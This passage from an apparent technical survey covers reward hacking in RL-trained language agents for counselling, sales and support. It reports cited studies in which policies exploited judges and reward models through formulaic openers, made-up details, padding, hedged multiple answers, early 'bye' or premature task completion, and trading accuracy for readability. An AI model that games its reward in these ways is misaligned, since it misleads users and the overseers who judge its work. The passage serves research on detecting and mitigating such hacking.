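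One example is a system that recommends content and has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If no attribute can go below zero, the designer does best when all four are 5, for a total of 20. An agent rewarded for only two of them raises those to about 7.1 each and lets the other two drop to 0, for a total of about 14.1.

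Conversations have limited resources too, such as the customer's patience and the length of a reply. A compulsory disclaimer leaves less room for sympathy. But courtesy and compliance often don't compete. An agent can refuse a refund kindly, and a model early in training usually makes enough plain mistakes that it can improve at both. The theorem also describes the end point of optimisation, and real training stops earlier, so it is better evidence of the direction of long training than of how much compliance a particular run will lose.

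### When a useful score becomes a bad target

If replies A and B are the only choices, fluency is a bad guide from the start because the more fluent reply is the worse one. Most developers would instead pick a score that is useful on ordinary replies, and much of that usefulness comes from distinguishing acceptable replies from terrible ones.

Add a garbled third reply to the example, with a fluency score of 0.1 and nothing for compliance or outcome. It is worth 0.02. If the agent starts by writing each of the three replies a third of the time, harder training on fluency has this effect:

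| $\beta$ | Before training | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the company | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

At first, training mostly removes the garbled reply, and the value rises. Once that reply is rare, training mainly shifts the balance from B towards A. The result is over-optimisation, even though the fluency score contains no errors.

This case meets the definition of reward hacking from Laidlaw and colleagues. Let $J(\pi, R)$ be the average true reward under policy $\pi$, let $\tilde R$ be the proxy reward, and let $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under a base policy. In these terms, the definition requires a positive correlation under the base policy,

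$$c = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_{\mathrm{base}}, \tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} \cdot \frac{R - J(\pi_{\mathrm{base}}, R)}{\sigma_R}\right],$$

and a trained policy with $J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\mathrm{base}}, R)$. With three replies, fluency has a correlation of 0.56 with value, and training at $\beta = 0.1$ leaves the company at 0.32, below the 0.35 it started with, so the agent has hacked its reward. With only A and B the correlation is −1. Fluency then doesn't count as a proxy, and the company's loss isn't reward hacking in this sense, though it is just as real.

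Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the change in true reward:

$$\frac{J(\pi, R) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{base}}, R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{c}\left(\frac{J(\pi, \tilde R) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{base}}, \tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1 - c^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The first term in the large brackets is the improvement in the proxy. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base policy, where $\chi^2$ measures distance and grows very quickly when the new policy gives replies the base policy rarely gave. In the three-reply example at $\beta = 0.4$, the bound guarantees an improvement of at least 0.16 standard deviations, and the actual improvement is 0.22. At $\beta = 0.1$, the bound is negative, so it doesn't guarantee any improvement, and the value falls.

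$\chi^2$ also limits the proxy's improvement to at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations, so the bound is only useful for good proxies. On the matchmaking platform, composite quality had a correlation of 0.27 with payment. If a proxy had the same correlation with the true reward, $\sqrt{1 - c^2}$ would be 0.96, and the policy would have to achieve over 96% of the largest proxy gain possible at its distance before the bound guaranteed any improvement. The company would also have to know $c$ for its true objective, which it usually can't measure.

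The bound suggests using a $\chi^2$ penalty instead of the usual KL penalty. In an experiment with a language model, where a large reward model stood in for the true reward, training with no penalty cut the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best $\chi^2$ penalty to 16.94, a difference smaller than the variation between KL runs. In tasks with many steps, what was penalised mattered more than which of the two penalties was used. In a simulation of blood-glucose control, penalising changes in single actions did not improve on the base policy, because small changes in each insulin dose added up to very different glucose levels. Penalising changes in the overall mix of states and actions cut the loss by about a third.

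### Which errors in the score do damage

Even an accurate score can mislead, then, but real scores also contain errors. Shang and colleagues, who showed that many such errors are harmless, trace the difference to how training changes each reply's probability. In the simplest version of their model, each reply $y$ has its own logit, a number that the model converts into a probability. Under policy-gradient training, the family of methods that includes PPO and GRPO, the logit changes at the rate

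$$\pi(y)\,A(y),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the reply's current probability and $A(y)$ is its advantage, here its proxy reward minus the current average. An error in the score has to work through these two factors.

If a reply's mistaken score is still below the average, its advantage is negative and training still makes it rarer. For example, a garbled reply that deserves 0.1 for fluency but gets 0.4 will still disappear when the average is 0.8. Shang and colleagues prove that an error in scoring a very improbable reply, for which $\pi(y)$ is close to zero, has little effect even if training takes every possible reply into account, including those it would never sample.

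Rarity gives less protection as training goes on. In the proof, the starting probability that counts as negligible shrinks exponentially with the length of training. In the formula for the KL-regularised optimum, the protection similarly weakens as training pushes harder, which corresponds to a smaller $\beta$. Suppose the odds of a forbidden promise start at 1 to 10,000 and its fluency lead is 0.2. At $\beta = 0.1$, training makes the promise about seven times as likely, which is still negligible. At $\beta = 0.02$, training multiplies the odds by about 22,000, making the forbidden promise the more common reply.

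The same two factors explain how an undeservedly low score can help. If a mediocre reply is much more common than the best one, its logit can grow faster despite its smaller advantage, and the policy concentrates on it. Training may then stall for an arbitrarily long time. In one simulation, the best reply was worth 1, a mediocre reply 0.8 and all others −1. When Shang and colleagues wrongly scored the mediocre reply at −1, the policy converged directly on the best one. A service agent might similarly get stuck offering to pass the customer to a colleague, which is safe but resolves nothing. Scoring such offers unfairly low could help the agent learn to settle cases itself.

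A bad but common reply can also hold training back if it gets a middling score, even if it never gets the highest. Reply A is a worse case because it is common and scores above average on fluency.

Shang and colleagues used these ideas to build an accuracy test for reward models that ignores mistakes unlikely to matter. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The new test usually predicted the training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Researchers who know which kinds of error are harmful in principle still cannot use that knowledge to pick a safe reward model in advance.

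### Over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of over-optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons between replies, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Finally, they optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold one.

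They measured the distance from the starting model as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ and compared two methods. One was PPO. The other was best-of-$n$, which leaves the model unchanged, writes $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. The gold scores fitted

$$R_{\mathrm{best\text{-}of\text{-}}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

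where $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the method and the reward model. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. Best-of-$n$ does best at $d = a/2b$ and has lost its whole gain at twice that distance. Reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and loses its gain at about 2.7 times that distance. The best-of-$n$ formula passed a demanding test: they chose it from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

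Random noise in the score doesn't fully explain the decline. Suppose that the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, $\hat X = X + Z$, both normally distributed. Picking replies with high proxy scores then partly picks out lucky noise, and the share of each apparent gain that is real is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

With equal variances, half of every gain would be real, so the true score would keep rising. The gold score fell, so the reward models' errors must have been of another kind. They may have been systematic errors, such as overrating a certain style, which get worse as the policy moves towards that style.

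A KL penalty did little to change this. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, regardless of the penalty's size. The penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, much like ending training early. They warn that this result could be sensitive to their training settings, and penalties did somewhat better in experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. A larger policy gained less from training but peaked at nearly the same distance.

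More recent work puts a number on the value of extra comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model where the true quality of replies follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the achievable gain is at most roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ is the permitted KL distance, $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and $p$ is the fraction of all replies that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(pM)$, increasing the distance brings no more gain and risks over-optimisation. The useful distance therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling on the gain by about 40%.

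Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction using a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard, so a model again took the place of the human. They selected and reweighted replies from a fixed model instead of training a new one. The square root of $\log M$ accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gains. This result concerns only errors about quality. If the people comparing replies don't know the refund rules, even 300,000 comparisons won't reflect those rules.

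Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on preferences, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted their results well. Correcting for reply length changed the trade-off but didn't remove over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. In the textbook chapter *Over Optimization*, Lambert calls over-optimisation unavoidable wherever the reward is a learned model. That is probably true if training continues without limit, but how soon the decline begins varies greatly.

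### The counselling model that began its replies with "Okay"

Most of these curves come from one model judging another's single replies. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) studied a setting much closer to customer service in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. At Sword Health, they trained a language model to act as a counsellor, using 10,000 anonymised samples from real conversations. For each conversation history, the model wrote 16 candidate replies, and a reward model trained on the preferences of clinical psychologists scored them. Training compared the 16 candidates with one another, as GRPO does.

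They tested the results on MindEval, a benchmark in which the counsellor talks with simulated patients for ten turns. An LLM judge rates each conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. When training used only the reward model, the benchmark score rose to 3.69, then fell to 3.37 by the end of the 200 training steps, while the reward kept rising. The decline was very uneven. The table compares the best checkpoint with the average of checkpoints from the last 50 steps.

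| MindEval criterion | Reward model alone, peak | Reward model alone, last 50 steps | With penalties, last 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.73 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | 4.32 |
| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.72 |
| Therapeutic relationship | 3.76 | 3.51 | 3.79 |
| Communication quality | 3.29 | 2.52 | 3.66 |
| **Overall** | **3.69** | **3.39** | **3.84** |

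Communication quality, which covers whether replies sound natural and free of formulas, accounts for half of the total decline after training on a score for good replies. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. Many replies restated what the patient had just said, explained the science behind an exercise nobody had asked about, or ended by offering a choice of two options. When one patient said that irritation "kinda took over", the model answered with a long recap, some encouragement and a list of three exercises. It also made things up. When told about a man meeting his wife for ice cream after her dental appointment, it asked what she had been like on their "first date".

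Starting a single reply with "Okay" does no harm. The failure was partly an omission, because the reward model scored one reply at a time and could not detect that the same opening was turning up everywhere. But giving it the earlier replies was not enough to make it penalize repetition. Baldo and colleagues also ran a version in which the model wrote up to four replies in a row to a simulated patient, and the reward model scored each new reply with the earlier ones as context. MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and the model fell into some of the same habits, such as asking several questions at once. The reward came only from the psychologists' reward model, so there was no patient satisfaction score for the model to exploit.

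Their remedy, Dynalize, adds penalties while training is under way. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies, sees which of them the training is about to reinforce, and writes a description of any bad habit that the reward model seems to favour. A smaller model then checks every new reply against the current list. The reward becomes

$$r(x, y) = r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x, y) - \lambda \sum_j h_j(x, y),$$

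where $h_j$ is 1 if the reply shows habit $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A penalty comes off the list when no reply in the sample triggers it any more. The counselling run produced 20 penalties. The one added at step 47 covers casual openers such as "Okay, so", and the share of replies starting with "Okay" had been growing just as it did without penalties until an explicit penalty arrived.

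With these penalties, the final score was 3.80 instead of 3.37, and the peak was 3.92. The final model also did better than the best checkpoint of ordinary training, so stopping ordinary training at its best point would still have produced a worse counsellor. In the last 50 steps, the reward was slightly lower with penalties, at 0.92 against 1.00. The main judge was the same model that wrote the penalties, but the benefit also appeared when two other judge models rated the same conversations. It was 0.46 and 0.64 points in their ratings, compared with 0.45 in the main judge's.

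The method also worked in creative writing. After training on the reward model alone, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and the benchmark score fell from 58.9 to 54.8 out of 100. With penalties, the final score was 60.5.

Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the reward model itself. They added about 15,000 new comparisons that favoured replies without the bad habits to the original 30,000 or so, then trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on held-out comparisons barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained on it still improved and then got worse, mostly through new habits. Correcting the known errors left others for the policy to exploit, so accuracy on a fixed test was again a poor predictor of how the policy would behave after training.

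The evidence for Dynalize comes from only one run of each kind in counselling, with simulated patients and LLM judges in place of people. Its penalties can target only habits that have already appeared and that a language model flags as bad. A company could presumably write a penalty for unauthorised refunds in the same form, but the model that proposes penalties would need access to the refund rules to detect a breach.

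### How policies exploit LLM judges

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) tested whether an LLM judge, which applies written criteria, is harder to fool than a reward model. They trained a small model to predict the next line of everyday conversations. The judge compared each prediction with what the person had said and scored it for similar meaning and completeness. The score rose steadily to about 1.4 out of 2, or 1.8 when the model wrote out its reasoning first.

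The model's predictions got worse after training on the judge's score. The average log-probability it gave the real human line fell from −3.56 to −4.4, and to −10.2 with reasoning, whereas ordinary supervised fine-tuning raised it to −1.72. Two people also compared 100 lines from each model with the real ones, without knowing which was which. The untrained model had a win rate of 36.5%, and the models trained on the judge's score won no comparisons.

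Their replies showed several tricks that raised the score:

- writing at great length, with many side remarks
- repeating details of the conversation back to the other speaker, sometimes word for word
- asking clarifying questions that nobody needed
- putting several alternative replies in brackets, so that one of them might match

Filters stopped some of the simpler tricks, but a reward based on length led to new ones. Most of these habits would annoy a customer, and an agent that hedges between several answers may never commit to the correct one. Some extra explanation may be welcome, though, because customer service is a different job from imitating people.

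Gandhi and colleagues had checked their criteria beforehand. They dropped two, on intention and style, because even a strong judge agreed poorly with people on them, and kept the two on which its scores correlated above 0.5 with human ratings. The small judge used in training agreed with the strong one about as well. So the small judge passed a reasonable test on ordinary replies but failed on the unusual ones that training produced. It had 3 billion parameters, as did the policy, and the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5.

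Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much a better judge helps. They trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) grading its answers against a list of criteria for each question. Three frontier models from different companies served as the reference. At regular intervals, the researchers measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three reference models rejected.

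Under the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. On a separate health benchmark, the model lost a quarter of its improvement between steps 200 and 450. Under the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% without rising, and the judge gave about a seventh as many wrong credits in total. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, most often accepting half of a two-part requirement. In customer service, a judge could make that mistake with a criterion such as "verifies the customer's identity and explains the fee", and a policy could learn to do only the easier half.

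*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a test environment that gives the judge a known bias, so that researchers can watch the policy learn to exploit it. It lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness as typical exploits. To make scoring harder to exploit, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes leaving out a random part of the criteria at every training step and scoring all attempts at a task on the same remaining criteria. A fixed template that satisfies the whole list then earns a high score less reliably.

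If nobody wrote a criterion for a quality, using a stronger judge or changing the selection of criteria won't add one. Mahmoud and colleagues found this problem even with their stronger judge. Frontier models preferred the trained model's answers when they compared them using the list of criteria, but preferred the original model's answers when they compared the same answers without the list. Training had made the answers more complete, which most of the criteria rewarded, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Judge errors can't easily explain the change in preference, because the same frontier models made both comparisons. However, the comparison without the list also relies on LLM judges, and the link between the criteria and the decline is only a correlation.

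## What changes when a conversation has many turns?

A sales call may contain ten or more replies, and the customer usually decides after the last one. An agent that trains on whole calls has to learn which of its replies led to the result, a problem that doesn't arise when the reward is for a single reply. It also has to learn from some rewards given at every turn and another given at most once per call, and training can favor either kind so heavily that the other has little effect.

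### Which reply made the difference?

Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models. In a conversation, this means working out which turn mattered and which words within that turn mattered. GRPO does not make these distinctions and gives every word of an attempt the same advantage. Zhang calls this a crude approximation that still works for short attempts. If a single mistake at turn 3 spoils a long attempt, GRPO penalizes the dozens of good actions that follow as much as the mistake. If a customer buys despite a rude remark, GRPO makes the remark more likely.

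One way to define the credit of a reply $a$ is to compare it with an alternative $a'$ at the same point in the conversation:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t, a] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t, a'],$$

where $R$ is the final reward and the agent continues in the same way after either reply. A developer can rewind a simulated customer to turn 3 and try another reply, but nobody can rewind a real one.

Recorded calls are a poor substitute if something outside the transcript affected both the reply and the result. Zhang proves that even the sign of the credit can then be impossible to determine. In a sales version of the proof's example, human sellers offer a discount to half their customers because of something they hear in the customer's voice, and everyone buys. Two different situations could produce these same transcripts. In the first, the discount won over people who would otherwise have refused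 and would have made no difference to the rest, so its average effect is +½. In the second, the people who got the discount would have bought anyway and the offer would have put the others off, so its average effect is −½.

PPO estimates credit with its value function. Suppose the function puts the chance of a sale at 20% before a reply and at 30% after the customer's answer. One estimate of the reply's credit is the difference, 0.1. Another subtracts the 20% prediction from the call's final result, counting a sale as 1 and no sale as 0, which gives 0.8 or −0.2. The first estimate depends on the accuracy of the value function, while the second needs no later predictions but is very noisy. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the usual method in PPO, blends the two with a setting $\lambda$ that runs from 0 (the first) to 1 (the second). A second setting, $\gamma$, discounts later rewards.

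Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) tested how much credit assignment matters in six negotiation tasks in *Iterative Policy Optimization*. Their method, IterPO, has the agent hold 400 conversations, then trains a second model to predict the final reward from each reply and the conversation before it. Standard single-turn GRPO uses that prediction as its reward, and the cycle repeats four times. They compared IterPO with GRPO that ignored everything after the current turn and with PPO on whole conversations. The scores below reflect both deal quality and speed, because each extra turn cut the reward by 10%.

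| Task | Starting model | GRPO, current turn only | PPO, whole conversations | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Project alliance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

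Looking ahead hardly helped when the parties haggled over one price, but it helped much more in three of the four tasks where they could trade one item or issue against another. PPO stayed close to the starting model, so training on whole conversations is not enough if the algorithm learns little about which turns mattered. IterPO's undiscounted rewards also rose in all six tasks, so the improvement did not come only from faster deals. But IterPO could learn only if the starting model reached some agreements. Jiang and colleagues say a model that almost always walks away may first need better prompts or supervised fine-tuning.

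### When almost no attempt ends in a sale

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $G$ attempts in a GRPO group have the same result is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G,$$

as *Stable-MM-R1* (2026) sets out. At the matchmaking platform's conversion rate of 0.5%, a group of four has a 98% chance of containing no sale. Only about 2% of groups would carry any information about what sells, and it would take a group of 139 to have an even chance of one sale.

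The groups that do contain a sale give an unreliable training signal. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) points out that when only one attempt in a group succeeds, the part of the update that comes from success depends on that attempt alone, so chance effects are not averaged out. At a sale rate of 0.5%, 99% of the groups of four with any sale have exactly one. The successful conversation in such a group gets an advantage of 1.73, and each of the others gets −0.58. If the simulated customer was easier to persuade that time, training still reinforces everything the agent said.

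He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, ran into this problem when training an agent to answer questions about past conversations. They could fit only four attempts per group on their single GPU, and at first they gave a reward of 1 for an answer that matched the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. This reward produced no training signal, so the model could learn only from a small bonus for correct formatting. They then switched to partial credit for words that overlapped with the reference. There is no equally obvious way to give a sales agent partial credit for a sale.

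As with the formatting bonus, a service agent with a mixed reward can still learn whatever the turn rewards measure from a group without a sale. Suppose the total fluency reward varies within such a group with a standard deviation of 0.1. GRPO divides by that deviation, so a conversation that is one deviation more fluent than average gets an advantage of 1. If one of four attempts earns a sale bonus of 5, the same difference in fluency changes the advantage by only about 0.05. At a conversion rate of 0.5%, 98% of groups would have no sale and would train the agent on fluency alone, with the larger advantages.

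### When frequent rewards outweigh a sale

Turn rewards can also win because there are so many of them. Suppose that an agent earns 0.5 for every fluent turn and 5 for a sale. One way of selling takes 12 turns and succeeds 20% of the time, while another takes 8 turns and succeeds 30% of the time. Their expected rewards are

$$12(0.5) + 0.2(5) = 7.0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 8(0.5) + 0.3(5) = 5.5.$$

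Training favours the longer conversation, which sells less. If $b$ is the reward per turn, $\Delta T$ the number of extra turns and $\Delta p$ the sales they cost, the sale bonus $B$ must satisfy

$$B > \frac{b\,\Delta T}{\Delta p} = \frac{0.5 \times 4}{0.1} = 20$$

to reverse the order. If the two success rates were 0.5% and 0.75%, the bonus would have to exceed 800.

Averaging the turn rewards instead of adding them removes the agent's incentive to prolong the conversation, but the agent can still exploit a flawed score. Baldo and colleagues averaged the reply scores in their multi-turn counselling run, and it still ended in over-optimisation.

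A per-turn reward can also make conversations too short. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes chat models that were rewarded for messages likely to receive a "love" reaction from users. Users tended to give these reactions as they finished a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the most heavily optimised one sometimes said "bye" at every turn. A "love" reaction at the end of a chat was a reasonable sign that the user was satisfied, but training optimised every message to get one.

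An agent can exploit a reward saved for the last turn if it controls when that turn comes. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), an agent that navigates software screens received most of its reward for its final output. It learned to declare tasks complete too early, and its reward rose quickly. A support agent that can close tickets could likewise learn to close them too early.

More frequent rewards can still be useful when they mark real progress. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared reward frequencies in a text-based game, where the starting model scored 0.29. With PPO, rewarding only completion raised the score to 0.41. A reward about every three steps brought no improvement, and one at nearly every step raised the score to 0.58. With RLOO, which compares attempts much as GRPO does, the same three frequencies produced scores of 0.35, 0.55 and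 0.55. The extra rewards marked progress towards the goal, but their value still depended on the algorithm.

### When a sale drowns out the other rewards

The opposite imbalance comes from variance. Suppose that the turn reward has a standard deviation of 0.1, the session reward has one of 2, and the two are unrelated. If the algorithm adds them and then normalises the total, it divides by

$$\sqrt{0.1^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.0.$$

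A reply that scores one standard deviation above average on the turn reward gains only about 0.05 in advantage, while a conversation that does so on the session reward gains about 1. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, for GRPO with very large groups and unrelated rewards, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. Here the correlation is 0.05 for the turn reward and 0.999 for the session reward.

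One reward scheme can suffer from both imbalances. On average, the reward favours 12 fluent turns over 8. But a bonus of 5 with a 20% chance of a sale has a standard deviation of 2, so in any single update most of the advantage reflects whether a sale happened. This noise shrinks with more data. Over 400 conversations, the standard error of the average session reward falls to 0.1, which is as large as the turn signal. High variance in the sale therefore slows learning from turn rewards but doesn't stop it.

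A reward other than the business outcome can have the larger variance. Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, using one score for accuracy and another for readability. The readability score varied more. GRPO training raised a Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. A judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. In one case the trained model avoided difficult Japanese words by returning a simple English paraphrase, which scored 0.99 for readability.

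Their remedy normalises each reward before adding them:

$$\hat A = \sum_i \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_i)}{\mathrm{std}(R_i)}.$$

With this change, the Llama model improved slightly on both scores and won 68.8% of comparisons. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum, then normalises it again across the whole training batch.

Separate normalisation causes a problem when sales are very rare. In a large batch where 0.5% of conversations end in a sale, each sale is about 14 standard deviations above the mean, so a few lucky calls can dominate the update. At a conversion rate of 22%, the figure is only 1.9 standard deviations.

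Putting rewards on the same scale doesn't guarantee equal progress on them either, because some are easier to earn. Liu and colleagues trained models to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. With both GRPO and GDPO, a small model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy dropped. In a larger model, cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. On one hard test, this raised accuracy under GDPO from 53.1% to 57.7%, although more answers exceeded the length limit. In a sales call, sounding polite is probably much easier to learn than closing the sale.

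### DuCA: separate scales for turns and sessions

In *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) applied separate normalisation to sales agents at Meituan. They used their method, Dual-Horizon Credit Assignment (DuCA), to train an SFT model for up to 70 steps against simulated customers with personas such as "price-sensitive" or "skeptical".

The turn reward for a reply $a_t$ is

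$$r_{\mathrm{turn}} = \begin{cases} \exp\left(-\dfrac{(\mathrm{len}(a_t) - 30)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) & \text{if the reply is valid,} \\[2mm] -2 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A valid reply earns a reward of up to 1, depending on how close it is to 30 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Validity depends on how much the reply repeats itself or the previous three turns, and on how closely it resembles the company's sales scripts. The paper also mentions a rule for style and tone, but the formula has no term for it. DuCA's turn reward is therefore a much narrower measure than the fluency score in the examples above.

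The session reward is

$$R_{\mathrm{session}} = \alpha\, I(\mathrm{conversion}) - \beta\, S_{\mathrm{violation}}.$$

Here $I$ is 1 if an LLM judge decides that the simulated customer intends to buy, and 0 otherwise. "Conversion" in this study means a judged intention to buy, not a payment. $S_{\mathrm{violation}}$ adds up penalties for prohibited terms and false promises, and the compliance score in the results is $100 - S_{\mathrm{violation}}$. The paper doesn't give $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but their values matter. If both were 1, a conversion would offset only one penalty point.

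DuCA trains two value functions, one for each kind of reward, and uses GAE to compute two advantages for every reply. For the session advantage, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, so a sale counts in full towards even the earliest turns. DuCA then normalises each advantage across the training batch and adds them:

$$A_{\mathrm{total}} = w_{\mathrm{turn}} \frac{A_{\mathrm{turn}} - \mu_{\mathrm{turn}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{turn}}} + w_{\mathrm{session}} \frac{A_{\mathrm{session}} - \mu_{\mathrm{session}}}{\sigma_{\mathrm{session}}}.$$

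Both weights are 1. A reply one standard deviation above average on the turn advantage now gains 1 instead of 0.05. PPO updates on the total, with a KL penalty. *MICA* (2026) similarly normalises immediate and long-run signals in different ways and then mixes them, in emotional-support conversations.

### What the sales agents learned

Yang and colleagues compared DuCA with the SFT model and three other training methods. REINFORCE++ trained on a simple sum of the rewards, GRPO normalised rewards within groups, and GDPO normalised each reward separately. An LLM judge evaluated simulated conversations with each agent.

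| Method | Conversion | Compliance | Average turns | Repetition across turns | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 22.23% | 59.11 | 11.41 | 35.87% | 51.70% |
| REINFORCE++ | 21.51% | 61.32 | 11.18 | 30.17% | 54.69% |
| GRPO | 22.88% | 65.40 | 12.49 | 15.29% | 61.19% |
| GDPO | 22.51% | 68.53 | 12.19 | 17.22% | 55.96% |
| DuCA | **24.44%** | 66.72 | **9.91** | **2.71%** | **49.21%** |

REINFORCE++ produced the result closest to the failure this report covers. The agent trained with it repeated itself less and complied more than the SFT model, but converted fewer customers. The reward included conversion, so leaving it out can't be the cause. The drop of 0.72 percentage points may also be due to chance. Establishing a difference that small at the 5% significance level would take about 25,000 independent conversations per model, and the paper gives neither the size of the test set nor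 any margins of error.

DuCA's lead over GRPO in conversion is larger, at 1.56 points (6.82% relative). Detecting a difference of that size would take about 5,700 conversations per model. DuCA also had shorter calls and far less repetition. But GDPO complied better, possibly because DuCA adds conversion and compliance together before normalising, so one can still outweigh the other within the session reward. A company with strict rules might reasonably prefer GDPO.

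DeepSeek-R1, a general-purpose model without this sales training, converted 22.85% of customers with a compliance score of 65.13, almost exactly the same as the GRPO agent. LongCat-Flash-Chat, another general-purpose model, had the highest compliance score, 70.17, but the lowest conversion rate, 19.99%.

### Does the explanation fit the results?

The paper gives two conflicting accounts of what goes wrong without separate normalisation. Its theoretical argument is that high-variance session rewards overwhelm turn rewards and stop the agent from learning linguistic skills, but its discussion of the experiments attributes the problem to frequent turn rewards diluting the signal from sales. Both accounts are possible, as the calculations above show, but they predict different results. Removing separate normalisation should mainly make the language worse if session rewards dominate, and mainly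 hurt conversion and compliance if turn rewards do.

Yang and colleagues ran this test, along with a version that trained on single turns only.

| Version | Conversion | Compliance | Repetition within replies | Repetition across turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DuCA | 24.44% | 66.72 | 4.20% | 2.71% |
| Without separate normalisation | 24.13% | 64.09 | 1.87% | 1.68% |
| Single turns only | 21.64% | 60.09 | 8.94% | 41.75% |

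Without separate normalisation, the agent repeated itself less, but its compliance fell by 2.63 points. This fits the second account and contradicts the theoretical argument. Some language problems, such as filler and stock openings, did get worse, but the printed turn reward doesn't score these directly.

Removing separate normalisation from DuCA lowered conversion by only 0.31 points, a difference that would take nearly 150,000 conversations per model to establish. Separate normalisation therefore explains little of DuCA's commercial advantage. Without it, DuCA's conversion rate was still 1.25 points higher than GRPO's and 2.62 points higher than REINFORCE++'s. The paper describes both this version of DuCA and REINFORCE++ as training on a simple sum of rewards, yet repetition across turns was 1.68% for the DuCA version and 30.17% for REINFORCE++. Some other difference between the two runs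 must account for most of the gap, and the paper doesn't identify it.

The printed rule for validity raises another question. A reply counts as valid if

$$\mathrm{Rep} \le 0.4 \quad \text{or} \quad \mathrm{Sim} \le 0.85,$$

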